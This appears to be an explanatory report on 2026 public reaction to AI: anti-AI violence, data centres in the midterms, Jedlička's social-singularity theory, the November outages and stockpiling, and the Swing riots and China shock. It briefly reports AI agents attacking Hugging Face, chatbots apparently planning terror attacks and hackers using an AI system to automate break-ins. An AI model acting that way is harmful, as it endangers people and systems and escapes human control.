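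ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for the suspect's preliminary hearing and new details of his mental health emerged. His motive may therefore be more complicated than his essays suggest.

Two days after the petrol bomb, someone fired a gun from a car near Altman's home. Police detained two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, a charge that does not imply a grievance against AI. Nobody was hurt in either San Francisco incident. Altman wrote that anxiety about AI was justified and called for calmer rhetoric on all sides.

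Violence has been very rare considering that most of the country opposes data centres. Experts cited by Combs (2026) in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* say that the industry's talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation, which may be one cause of the violence. PauseAI also warned that people with legitimate concerns are more likely to act alone if they have no peaceful way to be heard. If PauseAI is right, the votes in November may have made attacks less likely, though nobody can yet show this.

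### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November after many of their candidates campaigned against data centres. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race by 50% to 45.1%, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres, almost all of them negative, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

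Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters depend on the question. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. But in Pew's October survey, 44% called AI "very important" to their vote, ranking it eleventh of 16 issues, behind the economy at 84%. Voters can call many things a major factor, and their answers can overlap. Someone angry about an electricity bill, for example, might mention both data centres and the cost of living.

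Other exit polls suggest larger causes. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump and reported that most voters were critical of his tariffs and of military action against Iran. The AP Voter Poll indicated that inflation and corruption were central to the Republican defeat, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. A link remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This does not establish that data centres changed votes, because some people may have adopted the position of a candidate they already liked. Most Republicans opposed a local data centre but still voted mainly for Republicans, which suggests that the effect was limited. AI probably added to a Democratic victory that inflation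 and Trump's unpopularity had already made likely, and it may have decided a few close races.

The AI industry's political spending achieved less than its donors had hoped. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, supports the industry and counts OpenAI's president Greg Brockman among its donors, while Public First, which received at least $20 million from Anthropic, wants stricter rules. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). In the spring, industry money helped defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator known for his work on AI safety. In November, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina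 lost despite $4.8 million from a group close to Leading the Future (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

AI companies had set up "war rooms" against election disinformation, a widely feared shock. The Cato Institute found that, as in 2024, such disinformation had not become a direct problem.

### Jedlička's argument for a social singularity

Jedlička, whose paper appeared in August 2026, expected a reaction of this general kind. His argument has four steps.

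1. **Accounts of gradual decline assume a passive society.** This is his objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues. He supports it with history, since organised resistance has often accompanied disruptive technologies.
2. **People act on their interpretation of a technology.** When a company dismisses staff, the political effect depends less on whether AI caused the layoffs than on whom the public blames.
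3. **Interpretations become organisations, on both sides.** Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. People whose income depends on AI could likewise form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to defend it.
4. **A social break can therefore come before the technical one.** The expectation that machines will overtake humans could be enough to cause this social singularity. Jedlička excludes mere protest or delay, so the response must be strong enough to redirect the development, use or regulation of AI.

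Three further mechanisms could cause countries to diverge. The first is lock-in, in which an early decision becomes hard to reverse. Jedlička's example is the British Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. The ten-year ban in Kansas could have a similar effect, since developers who build elsewhere may not return when it ends.

Institutions also differ. The European Union's worker protections may soften the effects of job losses that would cause a revolt in the United States, and China's government can restrict both the technology and public discussion of it.

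The last mechanism is psychological. In one study that Jedlička describes, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. People attached to an AI may later defend it. Others may feel that AI threatens their freedom and resist it, a response psychologists call reactance. A resident might react this way on hearing that a data centre is coming whether or not the town wants it.

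### How well 2026 fits the argument

Events in 2026 support the first three steps of Jedlička's argument, since the public was not passive and both sides had organisations and money. But his conclusion concerns the expectation of a technological threshold, and most opponents of data centres complained about water, noise and bills, which would have bothered them even if AI had stopped improving in January. Fear of losing work to future systems is closer to the expectation he describes. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, supports a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Mehr News' *انتخابات اخیر آمریکا و آینده هوش مصنوعی* (2026), which drew on reporting by Axios. His position is also closer, but one senator's support is far from enough to pass a law.

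Opposition has not clearly redirected AI yet, either. Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. If all of that 45% stopped for a year and the rest continued, the country would fall behind by about 5.4 months' worth of construction (45% of 12). AI developers would lose less if they built in other countries, and Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. American construction had reached a record pace as recently as October.

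Delaying data centre construction could still help prevent a social shock by giving institutions more time to clear their backlog of problems, but it would not affect capabilities that already exist. Claude Mythos Preview and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran in existing data centres, so no ballot measure against new ones would have stopped them. Limiting construction also gives regulators no new power to inspect what happens inside data centres.

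Opposition could also make a shock more likely by deepening political conflict. In September, Trump blamed China for resistance to AI. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports a Justice Department warning that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals, even at a public demonstration, must notify the government or risk prosecution. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* describes documents in which police predict that AI protests will turn into unrest, and quotes a civil-rights lawyer who objects that agencies have long mistaken strong opinions for signs of violence. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that the company was watching its critics too. Threats against AI staff are real, and the police have to investigate them. But residents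 who worried about their water supply and then come under suspicion have a second grievance, and less reason to believe officials in an emergency.

The same campaigns can bring people together locally. Opposition to data centres is one of the few causes with majority support in both parties, and neighbours who have collected signatures together may trust one another more afterwards, even if their trust in Washington falls.

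Jedlička's theory does not show which effect will be stronger. He admits that it is not a complete predictive model and that its mechanisms may take years or decades to work. He also gives no threshold at which opposition becomes a social singularity. As a result, no evidence could count against the theory. It fits if protest stops AI, and it also fits if governments ignore the protest and AGI arrives, because he allows for warnings that nobody heeds. If ten years pass without an eruption, one could still come later. The theory is still useful as a warning against assuming that the public will stay calm.

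A testable version of this claim would need a place, a date and a quantity. An example might be that before 2030, new American laws will, for a full year, keep the computing power used to train the largest models at least a quarter below what companies had planned. Testing it would also require evidence of motive, since a law passed to lower electricity bills would not count. Researchers could collect that evidence by repeating the August survey's open question each year and counting how many people mention what AI may become.

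## The American outages of November 2026 and the rush for supplies

Nine days after the midterm elections, Microsoft's email service failed. Within a week, parts of American air traffic control, payments at the country's largest bank and a classified government network also failed. Officials found no coordinated attack, but shoppers still rushed to buy water, tinned food and generators. The rush had started in late October, before any of these systems failed.

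### Six days of failures

Microsoft 365, the subscription service that includes Outlook email and Teams meetings, began to fail at about 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday 12 November and recovered at about 11:10 the next morning, according to STL.News' *Three Major Outages* (2026). Microsoft blamed a defect that had been in its gateway servers since July. The defect caused problems only when some Teams traffic moved onto those servers while about 14% of their capacity was already out of use for another reason. At worst, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

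On Friday at about 3:30 p.m., communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide halt to departures, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). About 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and all landed safely (UA.News, *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17*, 2026). The halt was only the second of its kind since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it caused airlines to cancel more than 16,000 flights (Gulf News, *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel*).

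On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers reported delayed transactions and United Airlines had trouble getting planes off the ground. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* also lists a failure on the Friday at Workday, which supplies payroll software. On Tuesday, Apple and the hotel company Marriott had outages. So did NSANet, the National Security Agency's (NSA) internal network, which has no connection to the public internet.

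| Date | Organisation | Cause it gave | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft | Defect from July, extra traffic, missing capacity | More detail on 16 November |
| 13 November | FAA | Overload of old network equipment | Several, up to December |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Internal software bug | None known |
| 16 November | United Airlines | "Technology issue" | None known |
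| 17 November | Apple | Unspecified internal update | None known |
| 17 November | Marriott | None known | None known |
| 17 November | NSA | Routine maintenance | Official linked it to urgent repairs |

Most of these explanations come from the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*. United added that it had no indication of a cybersecurity problem, according to RedState's *United Outage Adds to Growing List of High-Profile Tech Failures* (2026), but never said what had gone wrong.

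The NSA described its failure as a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". The same day, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that institutions were installing repairs "because these vulnerabilities have been identified", and that this had happened at the NSA. According to a Fox Business report cited in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the flaws were in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and researchers had found them with the help of AI. Both accounts could be true, since scheduled maintenance can include an urgent repair, but only Clayton explained why the agency was changing the network.

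On 18 November, Clayton told a House committee that the failures were separate, came from "maintenance and technical changes", and were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Microsoft and the FAA had denied that AI was to blame. Duffy said SMART, the FAA's new AI tool, had played no role in the halt to flights.

### The router in Arkansas

The FAA took more than two weeks to explain what had happened. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, complained to the Los Angeles Times that officials had blamed a copper wire, then a supplier, then an overloaded network, then a router. Four days after the halt, Duffy admitted that "we don't have clarity yet" about the root cause.

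Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave a House subcommittee a fuller account on 1 December (Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). Together with what the agency had already disclosed, it gives this sequence:

1. **A failed installation.** On 21 October a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, tried to install a new router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He could not configure it.
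2. **A second attempt.** He returned on 13 November and met the same trouble. He did not know that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault, and he forced the change through.
3. **A flood of messages.** The backup for this line was an old copper one, and the fault spread to it. A broadcasting feature that nobody needed was switched on by default, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.
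4. **Recovery.** Engineers blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where data also looked wrong, and the network steadied.

The companies disagree about whose fault this was. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two kinds of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new one, believes it worked as the installer had configured it, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*. Duffy told a Senate hearing on 2 December that it was "our vendor's error", but accepted that the FAA had supervised its contractors poorly. He also said that L3Harris had not yet handed over its logs from that day, AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reported. Bedford had called the root-cause analysis complete a day earlier, without those logs, so the analysis may still need correcting.

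The government had its own interest in the explanation. After the halt, Duffy nearly doubled his request for money to modernise air traffic control, to $50 billion, and President Trump called Congress's new willingness to pay a "silver lining". The equipment is old, and Bedford described floppy disks, paper slips and staff who 3D-print replacement parts. But engineers caused this failure while modernising the network, so money alone would not have prevented it.

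Senators asked why this installation went wrong after 68 others had gone well. Those 68 successes did not rule out a serious risk. Even if 4% of such installations brought down the network, there would be about a 6% chance (0.96⁶⁸) of completing 68 without trouble. The technicians had good reason to treat the job as routine, but they had little evidence that the damage from a rare failure would be limited.

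### How failures outrun people

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who argued that serious accidents are normal in complex systems, described some of those systems as tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A postal service is more loosely coupled, because if a sorting office closes, letters pile up and managers have hours to send the vans elsewhere. The FAA's network received between 200 and 250 connection attempts a second, so an engineer who took five minutes to find the source would have faced at least 60,000 attempts.

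Microsoft's outage had a different mechanism, which a simplified example can show. Suppose that 100 servers can each handle 100 requests a second and that 7,000 requests arrive each second, so each server handles 70. If 14 servers are removed, as in Microsoft's case, and traffic rises by 15%, the remaining 86 must share 8,050 requests, or about 94 each, which they can still handle. They can also lose five more servers, but if a sixth fails, the other 80 must handle 100.6 requests each, which is too many, and every further failure increases the load on the rest. With all 100 servers running at the start, the system could have lost 19 and still handled the same traffic.

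All the numbers except the 14% are invented, but they illustrate how a defect could remain harmless from July until November. A possible remedy is for the system to turn away 10% of requests at the first sign of trouble. Those customers would have to try again, but the others would keep their service.

Backup equipment protects a network only if it does not fail for the same reason as the equipment it backs up. If a main line and a backup each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If half of the main line's failures also take down the backup, that rises to at least 0.5%, or at least fifty times as often. The copper line at El Dorado was a backup that shared a cause of failure with the main line.

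The halt to flights worked when other parts of the system did not, though it disrupted passengers' travel. Stopping departures for more than four hours kept more planes from flying without reliable radio and gave engineers time to find the fault while controllers brought down the aircraft already in the air.

### Whether the failures had a common cause

Some experts found six large failures in a week suspicious. Marlin called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency, perhaps a reliance on AI. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, thought it very unlikely that a common agent was responsible but could not rule it out.

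Whether such a week is improbable depends on how often large failures normally happen. If they occur independently, at an average rate of *λ* a week, the chance of six or more in one week is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2 + *λ*³/6 + *λ*⁴/24 + *λ*⁵/120).

| Normal rate of large failures | Chance of six or more in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
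| 1 a week | 0.06% | 3% |
| 2 a week | 1.7% | 58% |
| 3 a week | 8.4% | 99% |

If two failures a week are normal, a week like this one will probably occur within a year. The count also depends on how much attention failures get. United's problem delayed some departures for part of a day, and far fewer people would have heard of it if the FAA had not stopped every flight three days earlier. But a nationwide halt is rare by any count, and the calculation gives it the same weight as any other failure.

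The table also shows how failures can share a cause without an attacker or a common fault. Anything that doubles the normal rate from one failure a week to two raises the yearly chance of such a week from 3% to 58%. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested one such cause. He said AI was finding flaws so quickly that companies and agencies had to repair many at once, in systems that "weren't built to handle that pace of change".

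Good evidence supports Warner's account of the pressure. By mid-November, researchers had recorded 100,222 software flaws in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures that Lichtenberg cites. Microsoft fixed 1,474 flaws in its October update and 1,094 in November's. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency repairs often go into core systems within hours and without full testing. Suppose one repair in a thousand causes an outage. A company that installs 100 repairs a month can then expect an outage every ten months. If it has to install 300 a month, and skipping tests doubles the risk of each, it can expect one about every seven weeks. British regulators had warned financial firms of this danger in May, after Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

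The evidence that hurried repairs caused that week's outages is much weaker. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, wrote that most of the malfunctions appeared to come from attempts to secure systems against attack. The published causes clearly support this only for the NSA. Apple's update may have been a security repair, but the company did not say. The FAA was replacing copper wire, Microsoft's defect dated from July, and JPMorgan Chase did not explain where its bug came from. Warner may well be right about the general trend, even if most of these failures would have happened without it.

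Real attacks were also happening, which made the official denials harder to believe. Hackers had struck hundreds of companies and institutions in what became known as "Black October". On the day flights were halted, the FBI warned that criminals and hackers aligned with governments were using ARTEX, an open-source AI system, to automate break-ins. A week later, CNN reported that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of its national crime database, the second in recent months, according to *Even FEMA officials are worried about the string of outages* (Ma, 2026). The database holds records on fugitives, missing people and stolen property. *America’s Outages Expose A Crisis Of Trust* (Al-Aqidi, 2026) noted that it was unclear how much the intruders had reached and that nothing at the time linked the breach to the outages.

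### Why the buying began in October

Nik Modi, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, traces the rush for supplies to a Pentagon directive from late September. The military wanted its major bases able to run for 90 days without outside help if a war cut off power and supplies. People on TikTok and elsewhere misread this as a sign that a 90-day blackout was coming, according to The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026). The plan reached a wider audience in late October, when Fox News reported it.

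Other news seemed to confirm the rumour. The United States was at war with Iran, and the midterm elections were close. Governments in Britain, Germany, Norway and Japan were running campaigns on preparing for emergencies, and Britain's advised people to keep enough food, water and cash for three days. This was ordinary public advice, but someone already worried about a blackout could take it as a sign that several governments knew one was coming.

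A more specific rumour then spread online that hackers would attack the whole world on 17 November, empty bank accounts, and leave people without the internet for three months, about as long as the Pentagon's 90 days. The rumour was false, but Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan Chase all had failures in the five days before that date, and Apple and the NSA had trouble on the day itself. People who had seen the rumour already had a reason to connect these events. Whitney Phillips, who studies political information at the University of Oregon, told The Washington Post that uncertainty leads people to connect unrelated events.

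### What people bought

Sales figures show that the rush came before the outages. CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* gives data from the research company Circana for the four weeks to 1 November. Costco's finance chief also dated the stronger demand for rice, water and batteries to the end of October, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Panic buying hits Costco as technology outages fuel fears of widespread disruptions*. For the period of the outages, Consumer Edge analysed card payments for the broadcaster CNBC (etailment's *Costco*, 2026).

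| What the figure measures | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---:|
| Water-purification tablets | 4 weeks to 1 November | 154% on the year |
| Disinfecting wipes | 4 weeks to 1 November | 72% on the year |
| Costco's comparable American sales, without fuel | October | 8.1% on the year |
| The same, estimated by the bank Mizuho | Last week of October | 11–12% on the year |
| Sales at Survival Frog, an emergency retailer | 27 October to 16 November | 450% on preceding weeks |
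| Card spending at emergency-supply brands | 12–17 November | About 400% on the year |

Black Enterprise's *Americans Stockpile Emergency Supplies Amid Wave Of Tech Outages* (2026) reports the figure for Survival Frog. By Sunday 15 November, when only Microsoft, the FAA and Workday had failed, 21 of the 26 higher-priced generators on Costco's website had sold out, including one that cost about $7,000.

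An increase of 400% means people spent five times as much as a year earlier, but the outages caused only part of it. If spending at these brands had already risen by 154%, as sales of purification tablets had, the outages would have roughly doubled it. This is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different goods. Emergency supplies are also a tiny share of most shops' sales. If a shop normally takes $1 of every $1,000 from such goods, a fivefold increase adds 0.4% to its total sales. CBS News quoted another RBC analyst, Steven Shemesh, as saying people were preparing more "on the margins".

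Some suppliers ran short. Ready America, which sells survival kits, saw online sales rise about fivefold and offered customers bagged water because it could not get enough purification tablets. Its president had not seen such demand since the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Arvinte (2026), *Americanii își fac provizii pentru situații de urgență*, a Romanian summary of CNBC's report. Gun sales in October were about 8% higher than a year earlier.

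The evidence on cash is much weaker. An official at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief, told The Washington Post that they had taken out extra cash. Some Americans were keeping more cash at home, and a gold dealer reported more enquiries after the failure at JPMorgan Chase. These anecdotes cannot show whether withdrawals rose across the banking system. There were no reports of the kind of bank run the ESRB had warned of in June, even at JPMorgan Chase.

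Share prices fell sharply in the same weeks, with some of the worst declines since early in the pandemic. Ma attributes the losses to fear that the AI boom was ending and might drag down the economy. Investors with that fear would have sold technology shares even if Outlook had been working, so the declines are a poor measure of alarm about the outages. Smaller price movements fit that alarm better. Sözcü's *ABD'de kriz hazırlığı alışverişleri patladı* reports that a fund of cybersecurity companies gained about 3% in two weeks while technology shares in general were falling, and Wilkins (2026) notes in *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* that Costco's shares came close to a record.

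### From one buyer to a hundred

In a cascade, each person's action makes the next person more likely to act in the same way. The American sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this in 1978. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 buys a generator without waiting for anyone else, and someone with a threshold of 40 waits until 40 others have bought one.

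Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 buys first. That one buyer is enough for the person with threshold 1 to buy, two buyers are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have bought.

If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still buy, but nobody else would follow a single buyer, so the buying would stop at one person.

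In general, let *F*(*x*) be the number of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If *r* people have acted at one stage, then *F*(*r*) will have acted at the next, and the process stops when

*F*(*r*) = *r*.

In the original crowd, *F*(*r*) is always *r* + 1 until everyone has joined, but in the altered crowd *F*(1) is 1. The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, so an opinion poll would show no difference between them. An observer who saw 100 buyers in one town and one in the next would probably conclude, wrongly, that the first town was full of panickers.

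In the model, a small piece of news can also have a large effect. Suppose an outage slightly worries everyone in the altered crowd and lowers each threshold above 0 by one. Two people will now follow the single buyer, two more will follow those three, and so on until all 100 have bought. The same news would have changed nothing in a crowd where everyone needed to see at least ten buyers first.

Social media can start a cascade of buying without changing anybody's threshold for joining in, because someone who used to notice only a few neighbours' shopping can now watch dozens of strangers fill their trolleys in one evening. Shortages give people another reason to buy, as in a bank run, because anyone who waits may find nothing left.

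People may have reacted separately to the same news in November, rather than copying one another in a cascade of the kind Granovetter modeled. Daily sales figures could help distinguish the two. If people were reacting separately, purchases should jump after each outage and then fall back, while in a cascade they could keep growing through days without bad news. Buying did grow in late October without a major outage, which suggests imitation, but people may also have been reacting to the Pentagon story and the cyberattacks. The published totals combine many days, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

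### CrowdStrike and the value of a known cause

The failure of 19 July 2024 did more damage in a day than most of November's outages, but people knew its cause almost at once. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Its chief executive said the same day that the update was responsible and that there had been no attack.

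The July 2024 outage was a clear case of tight coupling, since the update had reached computers around the world before anyone could stop it. It did not lead to a rush for generators like the one in 2026. When an outage has a single known cause, people know what has to happen before life returns to normal, and they have little reason to expect their bank to fail next week for some other reason. After several failures with vague explanations, people can sensibly expect more. But the comparison is imperfect, because there was no popular rumour of a 90-day blackout then for the outage to confirm.

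Early statements about the November outages often denied an attack before giving a cause. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue University, asked how companies that did not know the cause could know that it was not a cyberattack. He was partly right, because in the first hour an organisation can usually say only that it has found no sign of an attack, and it would do better to say that. But an engineer who has matched a crash to the company's own update can rule out an attack long before working out why the update failed.

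### Trust in the federal government

Such denials depend on public trust, and most Americans had little trust in their government. According to Al-Aqidi, the Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 59% trusted the government in Washington to do what is right only some of the time, and another 17% never did. Party loyalty also matters, and many who doubted Clayton in November would probably have believed the same statement from a president they had voted for.

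The administration's response did little to reassure the public. Trump, travelling in the Philippines, told reporters "It's fine". On 19 November, a day after officials had reassured Congress, the White House removed the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, a former official of the Republican National Committee. His replacement, Kirsten Davies, had been the Pentagon's chief information officer and knew the subject better, so the change may have improved the government's defences. But anyone who suspected a cover-up could take the timing as proof that something had gone wrong.

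Two FEMA officials also told The Washington Post that they had trouble believing the outages were a coincidence, and one said "there is no leadership". Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican, demanded that the administration brief Congress immediately. None of this amounts to governance fracture, because agencies did not give anyone contradictory orders and the halt to flights was within the FAA's normal powers.

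Al-Aqidi advises officials to give people information they can use before the cause is known. Stranded passengers have to decide whether to wait at the gate, pay for a hotel or go home, and they don't need to understand routers to do so. Officials can say which services are down, where to get help and when to expect the next announcement, and they are unlikely to have to correct any of that later. If an official statement doesn't tell people what to do, they may follow a rumour that does, such as one telling them to buy water.

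### Disorder or prudence

Most of the buying was sensible, although the rumour behind much of it was false. A household that stored three days of food and water was following British government advice, and could eat the food if no blackout came. A $7,000 generator was harder to justify unless someone at home depended on medical equipment or the local power supply was unreliable. Reports from Costco, Walmart and Tractor Supply describe brisk sales and empty generator listings but do not mention looting or rationing.

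Well-informed people also expected more trouble. VandeHei and Allen spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security, all of whom expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the following 18 months. Bridgewater, a large hedge fund, was investing on the assumption that there was a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. These are forecasts, and some of the people who made them sell security services, but families who stocked up on tinned food on much the same assumption were not being hysterical.

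The harm comes from many households buying in the same week. Suppose a shop receives 70 packs of water a week and normally sells 50, and 600 households each want one extra pack. If their purchases are spread evenly over 30 weeks, the shop can serve them all. If they all come in one week, the shop has 70 packs for 650 customers, and 580 leave with none, possibly including a family whose tap water is unsafe. Each household may be acting prudently, but together they cause a shortage that could lead even more people to buy. Supplies bought in November can help later, because a household that still has its water at the next scare can leave more for others.

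## Two historical job shocks: the Swing riots and the China shock

Economists have closely measured two older episodes that come nearer to testing the common fear that sudden job loss would break social peace. The events of 2025 and 2026 cannot test it because none of them put large numbers of people out of work. In England in 1830, farm labourers rioted after machines took over their winter work. In the United States after 2001, factory towns lost jobs to Chinese imports, and their residents' voting changed.

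### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

English labourers threshed wheat by hand, using a flail to knock the grain loose from its husks, and this work earned them up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but early models were expensive and unreliable, and farmers bought few before 1810. A horse-driven machine let one worker thresh as much as five had before.

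The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830. They spread across 45 counties in the name of an invented leader, "Captain Swing", and included more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army eventually put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Historians also blame a bad harvest, an overstretched system of poor relief, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located them by searching 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers. They added the machines mentioned in the Board of Agriculture's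 surveys and compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

### What the soil revealed

Parishes with machines may have differed from the rest in other ways. Farmers who expected trouble may also have avoided buying machines, which would make the machines' effect on unrest look smaller than it was. Caprettini and Voth used soil type to address both problems. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil because most British clay was hard to work. Clay therefore made machines less common in a parish for reasons unrelated to the mood of its labourers.

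On average, a parish entirely on heavy clay had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. If clay affected riots only through its effect on machines, the number of riots that each machine caused was

0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4.

A direct comparison of parishes with more and fewer machines gives only 0.35 to 0.39 riots per machine. Poor records probably explain much of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned machines in only 36 of them, so there were several unadvertised machines for each recorded one.

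Even so, the higher estimate of 6.4 riots per machine implies more riots than there were. An average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which at that rate would account for 0.40 riots per parish, but the actual average was 0.31. The margin of error runs from about 3.2 to 9.5 riots per machine, and any value below 5 would be consistent with the actual average. Soil may also have affected unrest in some other way, for example if wheat farms had always left more labourers idle in winter. Clay soil made no clear difference to unrest in the decades before 1830, which is evidence against this, although the newspapers recorded few incidents in those years. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the machines caused riots than of how many they caused.

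The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing centre, it was only about a third as strong as in the more remote half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep. These results come from the simpler direct comparison, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. Riots were also more common close to Elham, the village where they began, as one would expect if people were copying their neighbours.

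### How economists measured the China shock

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of American manufacturing imports rose from 10.9% that year to 23.1% in 2011. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson named the resulting loss of work the "China shock". They compared commuting zones, which are groups of neighbouring counties that form one local labour market. A zone's exposure is

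*E* = Σ *s*ⱼ × *m*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ is the share of its workers who were in industry *j* at the start and *m*ⱼ is the rise in Chinese imports in that industry as a share of the American market. Suppose that imports of furniture rise by 30% of the market and nothing else changes. A zone with 20% of its workers in furniture has an exposure of 6 percentage points, and a zone with 1% has an exposure of 0.3.

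Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, and that demand would help American factories too. The economists therefore use only the part of the rise that came from China's growing ability to supply goods. They estimate that part from what other rich countries bought from China in the same industries.

In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016) made the well-known estimate of about two million lost jobs. Most of these losses were indirect. For instance, an iron mine can lose work because it supplies steel mills whose own customers have closed.

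| What the estimate includes | American jobs lost, 1999–2011 |
|---|---:|
| Factories competing directly with Chinese goods | 560,000 |
| The same, plus other factories linked to them by trade | 985,000 |
| The same, plus linked firms outside manufacturing | 1.98 million |
| Separate estimate from comparing commuting zones | 2.4 million |

The national total of jobs lost is less certain than the local damage. Comparing zones shows that exposed places did worse, but can miss jobs that the same trade created elsewhere in the country. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their methods captures every adjustment. Within exposed zones, they found almost no growth in industries that did not compete with China.

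The China shock also explains only part of the decline of American manufacturing, whose share of employment had been falling long before 2001. Direct competition from China accounts for about a tenth of the 5.8 million factory jobs lost between 1999 and 2011. The effect of imports also varied by country. Germany, which sold much more to China in return, lost fewer jobs. In Japan, places that specialised in the affected industries gained jobs, partly because their factories could buy parts from China, according to *Places versus people*, a research review by Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025).

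### Why concentration mattered more than the total

A May 2026 leader in *The Economist* notes that the two million jobs lost to the China shock over twelve years are no worse than a typical month's layoffs in America. Layoffs and closures end about 30 million American jobs in an ordinary year, or 2.5 million a month, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* (Ozimek, Harrison and Goldschlag, 2026). But the comparison makes the China shock look milder than it was, because most people who lose a job in an ordinary month soon find another. The estimate of 2.4 million jobs lost to the shock is already net of any jobs that exposed places gained in other industries.

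The losses were also unevenly spread. The Economic Innovation Group calculates that 82% of American workers had no direct exposure to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007, while about 5%, or six million people, worked in industries where imports surged. The ten hardest-hit commuting zones had 5.8 times the average exposure.

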